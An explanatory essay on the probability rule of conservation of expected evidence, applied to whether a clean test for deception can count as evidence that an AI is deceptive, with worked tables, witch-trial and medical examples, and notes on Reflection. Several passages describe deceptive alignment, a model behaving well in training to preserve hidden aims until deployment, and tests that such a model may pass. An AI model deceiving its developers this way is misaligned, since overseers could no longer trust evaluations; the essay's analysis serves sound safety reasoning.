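# Conservation of expected evidence: can finding no deception be evidence that an AI is deceptive?

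## The rule and the argument it is used to check

Conservation of expected evidence is the theorem in probability theory that a person's current confidence in a claim equals the average of the confidence they would have after each possible result of an observation, with likelier results given more weight. So if one result of a test would make a claim more probable, the opposite result must make it less probable. People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have used the theorem to check the argument that looking for deception in an AI and finding none may give developers a reason to suspect deception.

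The argument appeared in October 2022 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. *Smoke without fire is scary* (Jermyn, 2022) opens with the claim that if developers find the precursors of deception in a model but "suspiciously don't see deception itself, that's evidence for deception". Precursors are abilities or traits that deception needs. The opening sentence gives two examples, self-awareness and non-myopia (caring about what happens beyond the task in front of it). Jermyn's own list includes situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances) and attempts to manipulate the people who give it feedback. Jermyn was taking up a suggestion from Evan Hubinger, who had written the opening sentence in *evhub's shortform*, on a list of small safety ideas he thought somebody should write up.

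A reader objected in the post's comments that seeing deception is surely evidence for deception too, and that opposite results of the same search cannot both be evidence for the same thing.

### Where the name comes from

The rule's name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), an essay for a general audience on how to reason with probabilities. Yudkowsky later said that he had coined the phrase but was certainly not the first to point out the law. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier statements of it by Goldstein in 1983 and van Fraassen in 1984, among others. Probability theorists say that a person's beliefs form a martingale, their word for a fair game, in which a gambler leaves on average with the money they brought. Economists also use the word, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*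 (2022) states the rule as "beliefs are a martingale".

The word "expected" misled some of Yudkowsky's readers into thinking the rule meant that evidence should not change a belief. Another commenter gave the example of someone who thinks a ball is equally likely to be under a cup or not. Lifting the cup will move their confidence that the ball is there to either 100% or 0%, with equal probability, so the average is the 50% they started with. They can be sure that their belief will change but can't know in which direction, because if they did, they would have reason to change it that way before lifting the cup.

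### Spee's witch trials

Yudkowsky began his essay with the German witch trials of the seventeenth century, a very clear case of reasoning that breaks the rule. Friedrich Spee was a Jesuit priest who had ministered to women on trial for witchcraft and watched the judges at work, according to the publisher of *Cautio Criminalis, or a Book on Witch Trials*. He published the book anonymously in 1631. Its closing summary, available in English as *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, follows a defendant called Gaia from rumour to execution. A note in Sacred Texts' *The Methods of the Witch-Persecutions* explains that Roman law used Gaia as a placeholder name for any female culprit.

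The judges look first at Gaia's past. They count an immoral life as strong evidence of guilt, since a person easily passes from one evil to another, and a virtuous life as equally strong evidence, since witches take care to seem virtuous. If she shows fear in prison, they put it down to a guilty conscience, and if she shows none, they say that witches always hold their heads high. If she refutes every charge, they treat her eloquence as a new charge. If she rolls her eyes under torture, they say she is looking for the devil, her supposed lover, and if she stares, they say she has found him. When she names other people, the judges say that those who run away have a bad conscience and that the devil is holding those who stay at home.

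Any one of these inferences might be reasonable on its own, since guilty people do sometimes run. Yudkowsky remarks that an observer of a single case hears only one branch of the dilemma, while Spee, as confessor to many of the accused, could hear them all. A judge who accepts every branch can say, before anyone has asked about Gaia's past, that learning about it will make him surer of her guilt. He should then already be that sure, and the inquiry gives him no further evidence.

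Spee also noticed that the judges had asked only how well each kind of behaviour fitted a witch, and not how well it fitted an innocent woman. Gaia's fear is natural, he writes, because she has heard about the tortures, and her calm is natural because she is confident of her innocence.

Yudkowsky's modern example, which is closer to the AI case, is the claim that an absence of sabotage was evidence for a Japanese-American Fifth Column, a hidden group working for the enemy. He points out that anyone who makes this claim must also hold that an act of sabotage would have been evidence against a Fifth Column, which hardly anyone would accept.

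### The terms, in a doctor's surgery

A medical test supplies all the vocabulary that the check needs. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a doctor sees 1,000 patients with sore throats, that 200 of them have a streptococcal infection ("strep"), and that a throat swab gives these results:

| Result | Strep | No strep | Total | Share with strep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 180 | 40 | 220 | 82% |
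| Negative | 20 | 760 | 780 | 2.6% |
| All patients | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

"This patient has strep" is a *hypothesis*, a claim about the world that is true or false. The hypothesis and its denial form a *partition*, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. This partition is binary because it has two members. The doctor could instead list strep, a virus and an allergy as rival explanations of the sore throat and divide probability among the three. The full list, whatever its length, is the doctor's hypothesis space. The possible test results, positive and negative, form a separate partition, so a doctor may have three hypotheses but only two possible results.

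The *prior* is the probability of the hypothesis before the observation, here 20%. The *posterior* is its probability afterwards, which is 82% if the swab is positive and 2.6% if it is negative. Both posteriors are *conditional probabilities*, meaning the probability of one thing assuming another is true. The probability of a positive swab given strep is 180 out of 200, or 90%, but the probability of strep given a positive swab is 180 out of 220, or 82%. Someone who quotes the 90% as the patient's chance of being ill has confused the two.

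An *expectation* is a weighted average, in which each value counts in proportion to its probability. Before the swab, the doctor has a 22% chance of ending up at 82% and a 78% chance of ending up at 2.6%. With the unrounded figures, the expected posterior is

(220/1,000 × 180/220) + (780/1,000 × 20/780) = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20,

which is the prior. The two movements are of very different sizes. A positive result is fairly unlikely and would raise the probability by 62 points, while a negative result is likely and would lower it by about 17. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) draws the clinical moral that once a result has gone into the estimate, belief has no systematic tendency to drift further the same way. The paper also calls this an idealisation, because the risks that doctors work with in practice are estimates and can depart from the exact conditional expectations.

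The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result supports or counts against a hypothesis. It is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Gaia's judges had only ever estimated the first of these probabilities. For a positive swab, the ratio is 90% divided by 5%, which is 18. For a negative swab, it is 10% divided by 95%, or about 0.11. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the result is not evidence.

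### Three meanings of "deception"

It is much easier to confuse deception with the result of a test for it than to confuse a throat infection with a swab result, because "deception" can refer to a disposition, an act or a test result.

Here, a *deceptive AI* is an AI disposed to mislead its developers about its aims or abilities, whether or not any test shows it. An AI can have this disposition for a long time without acting on it. evhub compares a deceptive model to a factory-cleaning robot, which doesn't need to keep checking whether it has strayed into a jungle. The model likewise doesn't need to keep checking whether its training is over. It would reconsider its actions if its situation changed a great deal, but it may seldom think about this before then. Such a model could go through training without ever lying and still be deceptive in the sense that worries its developers.

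A model can be disposed to deceive, and try to, without succeeding. In a reply to a reader, Jermyn describes a model whose goal is to "preserve my values until deployment, then achieve them" but which isn't good enough at deception, so its developers see through it. In this strategy, which researchers call deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training so that its developers will leave its real aims alone.

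Whether deception is caught depends on the developers' test as well as on the model. A test result that reports deception is a *flag*, and one that reports none is a *clean result*. The *catch rate* is the probability that the test flags a deceptive AI, and the *false alarm rate* is the probability that it flags an honest one. For the throat swab, these rates were 90% and 5%. A test can therefore report deception where there was none or miss deception that occurred.

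Hubinger illustrates the gap between disposition and result by comparing training AI systems to be nice with giving many random programs a niceness exam and keeping the ones that score well. He asks whether an exam with rewards for a good score would pick out the humans who really are nice. One reader objected that most people are not good at faking niceness, which is a claim about the catch rate. If the reader is right, the exam would work tolerably well on people, but whether it would work on AI systems depends on how well they can fake.

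The sentence at the head of Jermyn's post uses "deception" in more than one of these senses. Developers fail to see "deception itself" in the sense that they catch no deceptive act, but the deception for which this is supposed to be evidence is a disposition. A model can have that disposition and show no deception. Whether finding nothing makes the disposition more probable than it was before anyone looked depends on how often models with the disposition show nothing, compared with models without it.

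### The order of the check

1. **State the hypothesis and the observation, each with its alternatives.** The hypothesis is "this AI is deceptive", and the alternative is that it is honest. The observation is a flag or a clean result. The prior has to date from just before the test, after the developers have seen the precursors. Signs of situational awareness may already have raised the probability of deception a good deal, and that rise must not be credited to the clean result that came later.
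2. **Assign the rates.** Put numbers on the prior, the catch rate and the false alarm rate before seeing how the test comes out. Yudkowsky gives the same reason for scientists' habit of writing down their predictions in advance: afterwards it is too easy to find a story for the branch that happened.
3. **Compute both posteriors,** including the one for the result that did not occur.
4. **Compare their average with the prior,** weighting each posterior by the probability of its result.
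5. **If they differ, find the fault.**

Posteriors calculated correctly from a single set of rates always average back to the prior. A mismatch appears when someone judges the posteriors by feel, taking each result separately and asking only whether it looks suspicious. According to Metodiev and colleagues, if merely thinking about results that have not come in yet gives a reasoner cause to change the prior, the original account of the possibilities was faulty or incomplete. In arguments about deceptive AI, this often means that the reasoner left out a possibility, or used "deceptive" to mean one kind of AI when picturing a flag and another kind when picturing a clean result.

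## Deriving the rule and seeing what it forbids

### The proof

The rule follows from the way probabilities add up. Let H be a hypothesis and E one possible result of an observation, and let not-E mean that E does not occur. P(H) is the probability of H, and P(H|E) is the probability of H given E. In the example of the doctor, H was "this patient has strep" and E was a positive swab.

Yudkowsky proves the rule in three lines in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. With the reasons added, they are:

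1. P(H) = P(H).
2. P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E). Either E occurs or it doesn't, so every case in which H is true belongs to exactly one of the two groups. The 200 patients with strep are the 180 who test positive plus the 20 who test negative.
3. P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not-E)P(not-E). By definition, P(H|E) is P(H and E) divided by P(E), so P(H and E) equals P(H|E) times P(E). The same goes for not-E.

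One of the essay's readers suggested a form that makes the consequences easier to see. P(E) and P(not-E) add up to 1, so P(H) is the same as P(H)P(E) + P(H)P(not-E). Subtracting this from both sides of the third line gives

0 = [P(H|E) − P(H)]P(E) + [P(H|not-E) − P(H)]P(not-E).

Each bracket is the change in belief that one result would bring, so the expected change is zero. In the swab example, the rise and the fall each come to 13.6 points when multiplied by their probabilities, so they cancel.

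Suppose that both results are possible and that each would raise the probability of H. Both terms on the right would be positive, and two positive numbers cannot add up to zero. Two negative numbers can't either. Because the terms must add up to zero, if one result would raise the probability, the other must lower it. This also rules out the position that a flag would increase suspicion but a clean result would mean nothing. If a flag would raise the probability of deception, a clean result has to lower it, though perhaps by very little. Yudkowsky describes the saying "absence of evidence is evidence of absence" as a special case of the rule.

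The argument works only if both results are possible. If E is certain, P(E) is 1 and the rule reduces to P(H) = P(H|E), so seeing E changes nothing. P(H|not-E) is then undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Annie Liang's lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, state Bayes' rule, the formula for getting from a prior to a posterior, only for events with a positive probability. A test that could never report deception, whatever the AI was like, would provide no evidence when it found none.

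A nearly certain result can provide only a little evidence. If E has a probability of 99%, observing it can raise a belief from 50% to at most 50.5%, while its absence could lower that belief to zero.

The proof works in the same way for any number of results, as long as they form a partition:

P(H) = P(H|E₁)P(E₁) + P(H|E₂)P(E₂) + … + P(H|Eₙ)P(Eₙ).

Metodiev and colleagues also derive this from Bayes' rule, which gives each posterior P(H|Eᵢ) as P(H) × P(Eᵢ|H) / P(Eᵢ). Multiplying each posterior by P(Eᵢ) cancels the denominator. The sum of these products is P(H) times the sum of the P(Eᵢ|H), which is 1 because some result has to occur if H is true.

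One of their examples amounts to an analyst who doesn't know how biased a coin is and gives a 50% chance that a particular later toss will land heads. Before that, the analyst plans to toss the coin twice. Two heads (a 30% chance) would raise the 50% to two thirds, two tails (also 30%) would lower it to one third, and one of each (40%) would leave it unchanged. The average, weighted by these chances, is 50%. So when there are three or more possible results, some may leave the probability unchanged, but the rest can't all raise it or all lower it.

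The list of possible results has to include learning nothing. Abram Demski makes this point in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), an essay on how people misapply the rule. He sometimes checks whether he is dreaming and concludes that he is awake. He almost never manages this check in a dream, so it almost never gives the answer "dreaming". Demski argues that the check is still worth something, because the alternative to concluding that he is awake is not checking at all, which is what usually happens when he is asleep. In his words, "'Yes' only requires the possibility of silence." Developers whose test sometimes crashes likewise have three results to consider: a flag, a clean result and no report.

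### Which result counts for the hypothesis

Swapping E and not-E leaves the equation unchanged, so the equation alone doesn't determine which one raises the probability of H. That depends on whether E is more probable if H is true or if H is false.

The derivation is short. P(H and E) equals both P(H|E)P(E) and P(E|H)P(H), so

P(H|E) / P(H) = P(E|H) / P(E).

The left side is above 1 exactly when E raises the probability of H, and the right side is above 1 exactly when P(E|H) is greater than P(E). P(E) is an average of P(E|H) and P(E|not-H), weighted by the probabilities of H and not-H. As long as H is neither certain nor impossible, this average lies between the two values whenever they differ, so P(E|H) is greater than P(E) exactly when it is greater than P(E|not-H). A result therefore raises the probability of a hypothesis exactly when its likelihood ratio is above 1, meaning that the result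 is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

The prior doesn't affect whether a piece of evidence raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis. Liang gives the example of a signal that appears with probability q if a drug is effective and 1 − q if it isn't. If q is more than one half, seeing the signal raises the probability that the drug is effective, whether the drug looked promising or unpromising beforehand.

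The prior does affect where the belief ends up. In another of Liang's examples, 1% of people have a medical condition, and a test comes back positive for 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't, a likelihood ratio of 19. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 19 gives posterior odds of 19 to 99, so someone who tests positive has about a 16% chance of having the condition. A result can therefore be strong evidence for a hypothesis that is still probably false.

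The rule doesn't specify which observation must count in a hypothesis's favor, so a person can satisfy it while holding very strange views. Yudkowsky considers the argument that God refuses to reveal His existence to test humanity's faith. Anyone who counts the lack of a revelation as evidence for God has to count the miracles in the Bible as evidence against. They could accept this and be consistent. A critic would then have to dispute their claim that miracles are less likely if God exists.

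By a theorem in Liang's notes, this freedom extends to any set of posteriors, with their probabilities, that averages back to the prior, provided the prior rules nothing out. Some possible observation would produce exactly those posteriors. The numbers in one of her exercises would fit a judge in a witch trial who thinks the defendant is one third likely to be guilty. He says a virtuous life would raise this to one half and a sinful life would lower it to zero. If he expects to hear of a virtuous life with probability two thirds, his posteriors average to his prior, since 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

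By Bayes' rule, the probability of a virtuous life is (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/3) = 1 given guilt and (1/2 × 2/3) / (2/3) = 1/2 given innocence. The judge must therefore believe that every witch lives virtuously and that half of all innocent women live in sin. These beliefs don't violate conservation of expected evidence, but he would have trouble defending them. For a test of an AI, the corresponding figures come from the test's catch rate and false alarm rate.

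### Predicting the direction of a change

In the ball-and-cup example, the person had no idea which way their belief would move. This is because the case is symmetrical: the belief starts at 50% and the evidence is equally likely to point either way. In other cases, the direction can be quite predictable. People sometimes take the rule to be that the direction must be unpredictable, which is the first mistake on Demski's list.

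Demski's example is a universal law that a person already mostly believes. Their next observation could be a counterexample, which would destroy the belief, but it probably won't be, and then their confidence must rise a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they are 95% sure of the law and that if it is false, the next observation has a 20% chance of being a counterexample. The probability of seeing a counterexample is then 5% × 20%, or 1%. There is a 99% chance that their confidence will rise by about one point, to 96%, and a 1% chance that it will fall by 95 points. The expected change is zero, even though they can be almost certain that they will become more confident.

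This can happen even when the evidence isn't decisive. Metodiev and colleagues describe an analyst who starts by giving equal probability to two claims. For a coin, these would be that it is fair and that its bias could be anything. After five heads in a row, the probability of the second claim has risen to 84%. The analyst now gives about an 80% chance to another head, which would raise that probability by 6 points, and a 20% chance to a tail, which would lower it by 24 points. Similarly, developers who think their AI is probably honest can expect a test to come back clean and slightly lower their suspicion.

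Yudkowsky later made an argument about forecasting when AI will match human abilities that seems to conflict with the rule. Some forecasters compare the computing power AI would need with that of the human brain. Yudkowsky argued that learning almost any specific fact about how brains and AI systems use computation would make these forecasters trust the comparison less, and that they should be able to foresee this without knowing the facts. Yet he had written in 2007 that no plan, however clever, could let a person expect to become more confident on average.

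The remark makes sense as advice to correct the prior. Let E be the discovery of any fact that would raise the probability of H. If almost any fact would do so, then P(E) is close to 1, and by the rule P(H) must be nearly equal to P(H|E). Someone who believes that P(H|E) is well above P(H) therefore has inconsistent beliefs. Yudkowsky's advice is to adjust P(H) now, before learning the facts.

The rule also applies to everyday planning. Suppose a manager says a project has a 70% chance of finishing on time. She also thinks there is a 90% chance that something will go wrong, which would lower her estimate to 40%, and a 10% chance that nothing will, which would raise it to 90%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 90%, or 45%, so her 70% cannot be right if the other figures are. The rule doesn't determine which figure is wrong, and setbacks may be rarer than she thinks. But people are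 known to plan as if everything will go smoothly even when they expect some setback, so the 70% is most likely the wrong figure.

Someone who believes in a universal law could also say that almost any observation would make them more confident, and they would have nothing to correct, because the many small rises in confidence are balanced by one unlikely but large fall. Anyone who expects their confidence to move in one direction should be able to name the unlikely finding that would move it a long way in the other. Developers who say that nearly everything they might discover about a model would make them more suspicious should therefore be able to name the discovery that would greatly reassure them. If they can't, they should already be more suspicious than they are.

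### The same rule in other fields

The rule follows from the *law of total expectation*, or law of iterated expectations, by which the average of a whole equals the average of its groups' averages, weighted by group size. A school's average exam mark, for instance, is the average of its class averages, with larger classes counting for more. To apply the law to beliefs, let X be 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false. The expectation of X is then P(H), the prior, and its expectation given a particular result is the posterior for that result. By the law, the expected posterior therefore equals the prior.

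A *martingale* is a sequence of uncertain quantities in which the expected next value, given everything observed so far, equals the present value. A person's probability for a hypothesis is a martingale as observations come in, because each posterior becomes the prior for the next observation and the rule applies again at each step. Metodiev and colleagues note that the expected posterior is the same whether an analyst looks ahead one observation or 100 billion.

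Economists call a set of possible posteriors *Bayes plausible* if it averages to the prior. They use the idea to study what a person can achieve by choosing which information others receive. Someone who designs an investigation can arrange for a high chance of a small change in belief or a low chance of a large one, but cannot shift the average posterior. Yudkowsky likewise concludes that people investigating for themselves can seek evidence to test a theory, but never to confirm it.

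Philosophers discuss a closely related principle called *Reflection*, which concerns a person's opinions about their own future opinions. Bas van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, gives a general version, which requires a person's current opinion about an event to lie within the range of opinions they think they may hold later. For precise probabilities, he derives a stronger version:

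P(A | my later probability for A is x) = x.

If I knew that tomorrow I would give rain a probability of 80%, I should give it 80% today. If I don't know what tomorrow's probability will be, I should average the values it might take, weighted by how likely each one is. Today's probability should therefore equal the expected value of tomorrow's.

Van Fraassen illustrates the principle with a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news. The forecaster has a manual for revising his forecasts overnight, and whatever new data come in, it will lead him to announce less than 20% in the morning. A gambler could exploit this fault by selling him a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, for 50 cents in the evening, and buying it back for less than 20 cents in the morning. The forecaster would lose more than 30 cents whatever the weather. Van Fraassen had used such betting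 arguments earlier, but by 1995 he preferred not to depend on them. He thought that a forecaster who took his job seriously would want to fix the manual anyway, because his evening forecast was supposed to be the best available estimate of the morning one.

### From the theorem to a person's later belief

The theorem concerns a single probability distribution at a single time. P(H|E) is the probability a person gives to H now, supposing that E will occur. The proof does not cover what they will believe after E occurs. A juror could have consistent probabilities before a trial and still come out surer of the defendant's guilt whatever the witnesses said. The juror would have failed to follow the probabilities they started with, but the theorem would still hold.

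Concluding that a person's expected later belief equals their present one also requires assuming *conditionalization*. This means that on learning E, and nothing more, the person will move to the probability they had assigned to H given E. They must also expect to do this, and the things they might learn must form a partition. Van Fraassen shows that anyone who meets these conditions satisfies Reflection. He does not think that rationality always requires conditionalization, and he regards Reflection as a weaker demand that could apply to people who change their minds in other ways.

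Metodiev and colleagues argue in the opposite direction, from conservation to Bayes' rule. They assume that a person already uses Bayes' rule for every event made up of several outcomes, such as five heads in the first five tosses. They then prove that the person's beliefs after each detailed outcome will average back correctly only if those beliefs also follow Bayes' rule, apart from exceptions with a total probability of zero. Because the proof assumes Bayes' rule, as they acknowledge, it is a better argument for using the rule consistently than for adopting it in the first place.

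The best-known objection to Reflection is the case of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before his ship passed the sirens. As van Fraassen tells it, Ulysses believes that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous, but expects that when he hears the song he will believe that steering there leads to peace and happiness. His present opinion lies outside the range of his expected later opinions, yet he seems entirely rational. Other critics have imagined a mind-altering drug and a worm that infests the brain.

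Van Fraassen replies that if the person will have lost control of their thinking, like someone who talks in their sleep or repeats what a torturer dictates, their words won't express their own opinion, so Reflection doesn't apply. If they will still be in control, he says, they should commit to changing their mind only for good reasons. He imagines a scientist whose team has discovered that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, the view that everything is physical. The scientist is about to have that deficiency for five years. They should say that, having been warned, they will take care not to be swayed by it.

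This reply depends on treating a statement of probability partly as a commitment. Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on reflection*, doubted that this view was especially well suited to explaining Reflection. But they agreed that the principle, properly interpreted, was less counterintuitive than it looked, and thought this left the status of the supposed counterexamples open.

Richard Jeffrey's simpler solution was to limit Reflection to changes of mind that the person now considers reasonable. Van Fraassen resisted because he wanted to defend the principle unamended. For questions about evidence, though, we lose very little by amending it. Ulysses doesn't expect the song to tell him anything about the rocks, so he has no reason to adopt his later opinion in advance.

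Forgetting causes a different problem. William Talbott pointed out that a person can be certain what they had for breakfast today and also expect that in a year they will think it unlikely they ate that on this particular day. Van Fraassen answers that in a year they should have a definite opinion about how often they used to eat, say, croissants, but no opinion about any single day. That seems doubtful, because someone who remembers eating croissants twice a week could sensibly give a probability of two in seven for any given day. A simpler answer is that the rule describes the effect of gaining an observation, and a person who forgets has lost one.

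The hardest objection concerns a person who stays sober, forgets nothing and always conditionalizes. In *The Value of Biased Information*, Nilanjan Das describes someone about to enter a room who is 99% confident that one of its walls is red and made of sandalwood. There is a small chance that the wall is white under a red light, and an equally small chance that it is ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume, but the visitor knows that the two tricks won't occur together. Das assumes that a visitor who sees a red wall in normal light comes to know that it is red. A visitor who is tricked gains no such knowledge and has no clue that a trick has taken place.

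| The wall | Prior | What the visitor learns | Posterior for "red and sandalwood" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, sandalwood | 99% | It is red and sandalwood | 100% |
| White, sandalwood | 0.5% | It is sandalwood | 99.5% |
| Red, ordinary wood | 0.5% | It is red | 99.5% |

The visitor's confidence rises in all three cases. The theorem still holds because the three things the visitor might learn don't form a partition. If the wall is red and made of sandalwood, all of them are true. When the wall is white, it looks red, so the visitor can't tell that they have learned only that it is sandalwood. If they could, they would realise that the light was a trick, and their belief would drop to zero. The average would then be 0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0%, which is the prior.

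Das shows that this has odd practical consequences. Suppose the visitor can choose between a sure payment of 0.9925 and a gamble that pays 1 if the wall is red and sandalwood. Before entering, they prefer the sure payment, since the gamble is worth only 0.99 to them. After entering, they will prefer the gamble whatever they see. So by the standards they hold before entering, they would do better to choose before they look, even though looking is free.

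Kevin Dorst replies that such cases are impossible. In his view, two bodies of evidence a person might receive can overlap only if one contains everything in the other. Das finds this implausible here, because a trick of the light shouldn't affect the visitor's sense of smell. Another reply is that the visitor's evidence is only about appearances. On this view, they learn that the wall looks red and smells of sandalwood, which they were certain of beforehand, so their confidence stays at 99%. Das objects that people can be wrong even about their own sensations, as when someone who expects hot water from a tap briefly mistakes icy water for scalding. He adds that this view of evidence makes it hard to justify believing in an external world. He also doubts that giving up conditionalization would help, since in a simpler version of the case a visitor who refused to become more confident would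 be ignoring evidence they had.

Developers testing an AI can avoid the difficulty without settling what evidence is if they conditionalize on the test report. A completed test produces either a flag or a clean result, and they can read which. The difficulty would return if they took a clean result to mean that the AI had not deceived anyone during the test, because that may be false, just as the wall may be white, and the report would not reveal the mistake.

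## Checking the argument with two hypotheses

### Stating the observation

When developers test an AI for deception, the results to compare are "the test flagged" and "the test did not flag". Neither result establishes whether the AI deceived them or was honest. Someone who records a clean result as "it was honest" has ruled out deception, however poor the test was.

Demski recommends putting the act of observing into the formula. If obs(E) means that someone has observed E, the rule becomes

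P(H) = P(H|obs(E))P(obs(E)) + P(H|not-obs(E))P(not-obs(E)).

The second term contains not-obs(E), the failure to observe E, which is easy to confuse with obs(not-E), an observation that E is false. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* states that evidence is balanced between making an observation and not making it. Few tests could observe honesty, because they look for deception and either report some or don't.

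The Monty Hall puzzle shows what goes wrong when someone describes an observation incompletely. One of three doors hides a car, and each of the others hides a goat. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, choosing at random if both hide goats. Suppose he opens door 3. A contestant who records this only as "the car is not behind door 3" gives each remaining door a probability of one half. The same reasoning would have given door 1 a probability of one half if the host had opened door 2. Door 1's probability would therefore rise from one third to one half whichever door he opened, which violates conservation of expected evidence.

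"Not behind door 2" and "not behind door 3" don't form a partition, because both are true if the car is behind door 1. The events that do form one are "the host opened door 2" and "the host opened door 3". The host opens door 3 half the time if the car is behind door 1 and every time if it is behind door 2. So after he opens door 3, the chance that the car is behind door 1 is still one third, and the chance that it is behind door 2 is two thirds.

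*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) attributes mistakes like this to "conditioning within the wrong sample space", meaning a list of possibilities that leaves out how the contestant got the information. *Updating Probabilities* calls the fuller list the sophisticated space. For this puzzle, it includes where the car is and what the host would have done in every circumstance. For a test of an AI, the catch rate and the false alarm rate provide the equivalent information, which is the chance of each report for each kind of AI.

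*Updating Probabilities* also warns that it is often unclear what belongs on the fuller list, and that people may realize only afterward that they needed one. Suppose a developer publishes its test results only when they are clean. An outsider can then observe either a published clean result or silence, and so has some reason to worry about the models on which the developer has published nothing.

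"No one has caught this AI deceiving" is true both of an AI that passed a test for deception and of one that never took the test, but only the first has produced a clean result. If the decision not to test had nothing to do with the AI, the probability of deception should not change. If the developers skipped the test because they feared the result, their decision is itself evidence.

### A prior of 30%

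Suppose that developers give a 30% probability that their AI is deceptive, and that their test has a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The numbers are invented. Among 1,000 AIs like this one, the test would give these results:

| Result | Deceptive | Honest | Total | Share deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 180 | 70 | 250 | 72% |
| Clean result | 120 | 630 | 750 | 16% |
| All AIs | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |

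A flag has a probability of 25% and would raise the probability of deception to 72%. A clean result has a probability of 75% and would lower it to 16%. The average is

0.25 × 72% + 0.75 × 16% = 18% + 12% = 30%,

which is the prior.

A clean result counts in favour of honesty, because 90% of honest AIs would pass and only 40% of deceptive ones would. Its likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 90%, or about 0.44. A good deal of suspicion remains, since 120 of the 750 AIs that pass are deceptive. Someone who thinks about those 120 may feel that passing is just what a deceptive AI would do, but this overlooks how much more often honest AIs pass.

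Now suppose one of the developers finds the lack of any visible deception suspicious. She says that a clean result would take her from 30% to 40% and that a flag would take her to 72%. She expects a clean result three times out of four, so her average is 0.25 × 72% + 0.75 × 40%, or 48%, which doesn't match her prior of 30%. The clean result alone contributes 0.75 × 40%, or 30%. To keep both the 30% and the 40%, she would therefore have to lower the 72% to 0%, which means that catching the AI in deception would convince her it was honest.

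If the developers test a randomly chosen half of the 1,000 AIs, they get 125 flags and 375 clean results, and leave 500 AIs untested. The 875 AIs without a flag include 60 deceptive ones that passed and 150 that nobody tested, so 24% of them are deceptive. Someone who knows only that no one has reported deception in a particular AI should therefore put the probability that it is deceptive at 24%. They should lower that to 16% if they learn that it passed, or raise it back to 30% if they learn that nobody tested it.

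### When the test is weak

People usually distrust a clean result because they think the test is easy to fool, which would mean its catch rate is low. The table shows the effect of changing the catch rate while keeping the prior at 30% and the false alarm rate at 10%.

| Catch rate | Chance of a flag | After a flag | After a clean result | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 72% | 16% | 30% |
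| 15% | 11.5% | 39.1% | 28.8% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

With a catch rate of 15%, a clean result lowers the probability of deception by just over one percentage point. The developers are right to find it unimpressive, but it is still weak evidence of honesty and gives them no reason to become more suspicious. As the catch rate falls towards 10%, the effect of a clean result shrinks to zero. A clean result would raise the probability of deception only if the test flagged deceptive AIs less often than honest ones, and anyone who claims that it does needs to explain why.

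Downey argues in *Absence of Evidence* that absence of evidence is very often evidence of absence, though only sometimes strong evidence. His example is unicorns. People have explored most of the world's land without finding one, which is strong evidence that they don't exist. If people had only searched one small wood, finding none would be very weak evidence against unicorns, but it still wouldn't suggest that they lived somewhere else.

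The lower catch rate also makes a flag weaker evidence, so a flag now raises the probability of deception to 39.1% instead of 72%. Yudkowsky notes in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that people who play down one possible result must play down its opposite equally. The rise after a flag and the fall after a pass, each multiplied by the probability of that result, are both 10.5 points for the stronger test and about 1 point for the weaker one. A critic who says that deceptive AIs would easily pass must therefore expect to learn less from the test as a whole.

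The critic can still treat a flag as strong evidence of deception, provided that flags are rare. Suppose the catch rate is 15% but the false alarm rate is only 0.1%. A flag would then raise the probability of deception from 30% to 98%, while a clean result would lower it to 27%. Both figures are consistent with the 30% prior because the chance of a flag is under 5%. It is therefore reasonable to think that a flag would be strong evidence of deception and that a clean result is only weak evidence against it. Many people who are wary of clean results probably hold this view, and they go wrong only if they conclude that a clean result is evidence of deception.

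It helps when developers state a test's result and its strength separately. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR lists the claim that Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals, which is a clean result. It separately lists the claim that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from this kind of assessment, which amounts to a high catch rate. A reader who accepts the first claim but doubts the second should lower their suspicion only slightly, as in the 15% row of the table.

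### Averages if the AI is deceptive and if it is honest

The average posterior equals the prior only if the reasoner weights the results by their own probabilities. The developers' 25% chance of a flag is a mixture of the 60% chance they would give it if the AI were deceptive and the 10% chance if it were honest. If the AI is in fact deceptive, their average posterior is

0.6 × 72% + 0.4 × 16% = 49.6%,

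and if it is honest, the average is

0.1 × 72% + 0.9 × 16% = 21.6%.

So the test tends to move the developers towards the truth, whether or not the AI is deceptive. They can't use this to adjust their estimate beforehand, because they don't know which average applies. Weighting the two averages by their probabilities of 30% and 70% gives 0.3 × 49.6% + 0.7 × 21.6% = 30%, which is their original estimate.

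A developer would be mistaken to become more suspicious now just because she can expect to end up more suspicious if the AI is deceptive. The 49.6% applies only if the AI is deceptive, and she doesn't know whether it is. The same mistaken reasoning would also let her start from the 21.6% and conclude that she ought to be less suspicious.

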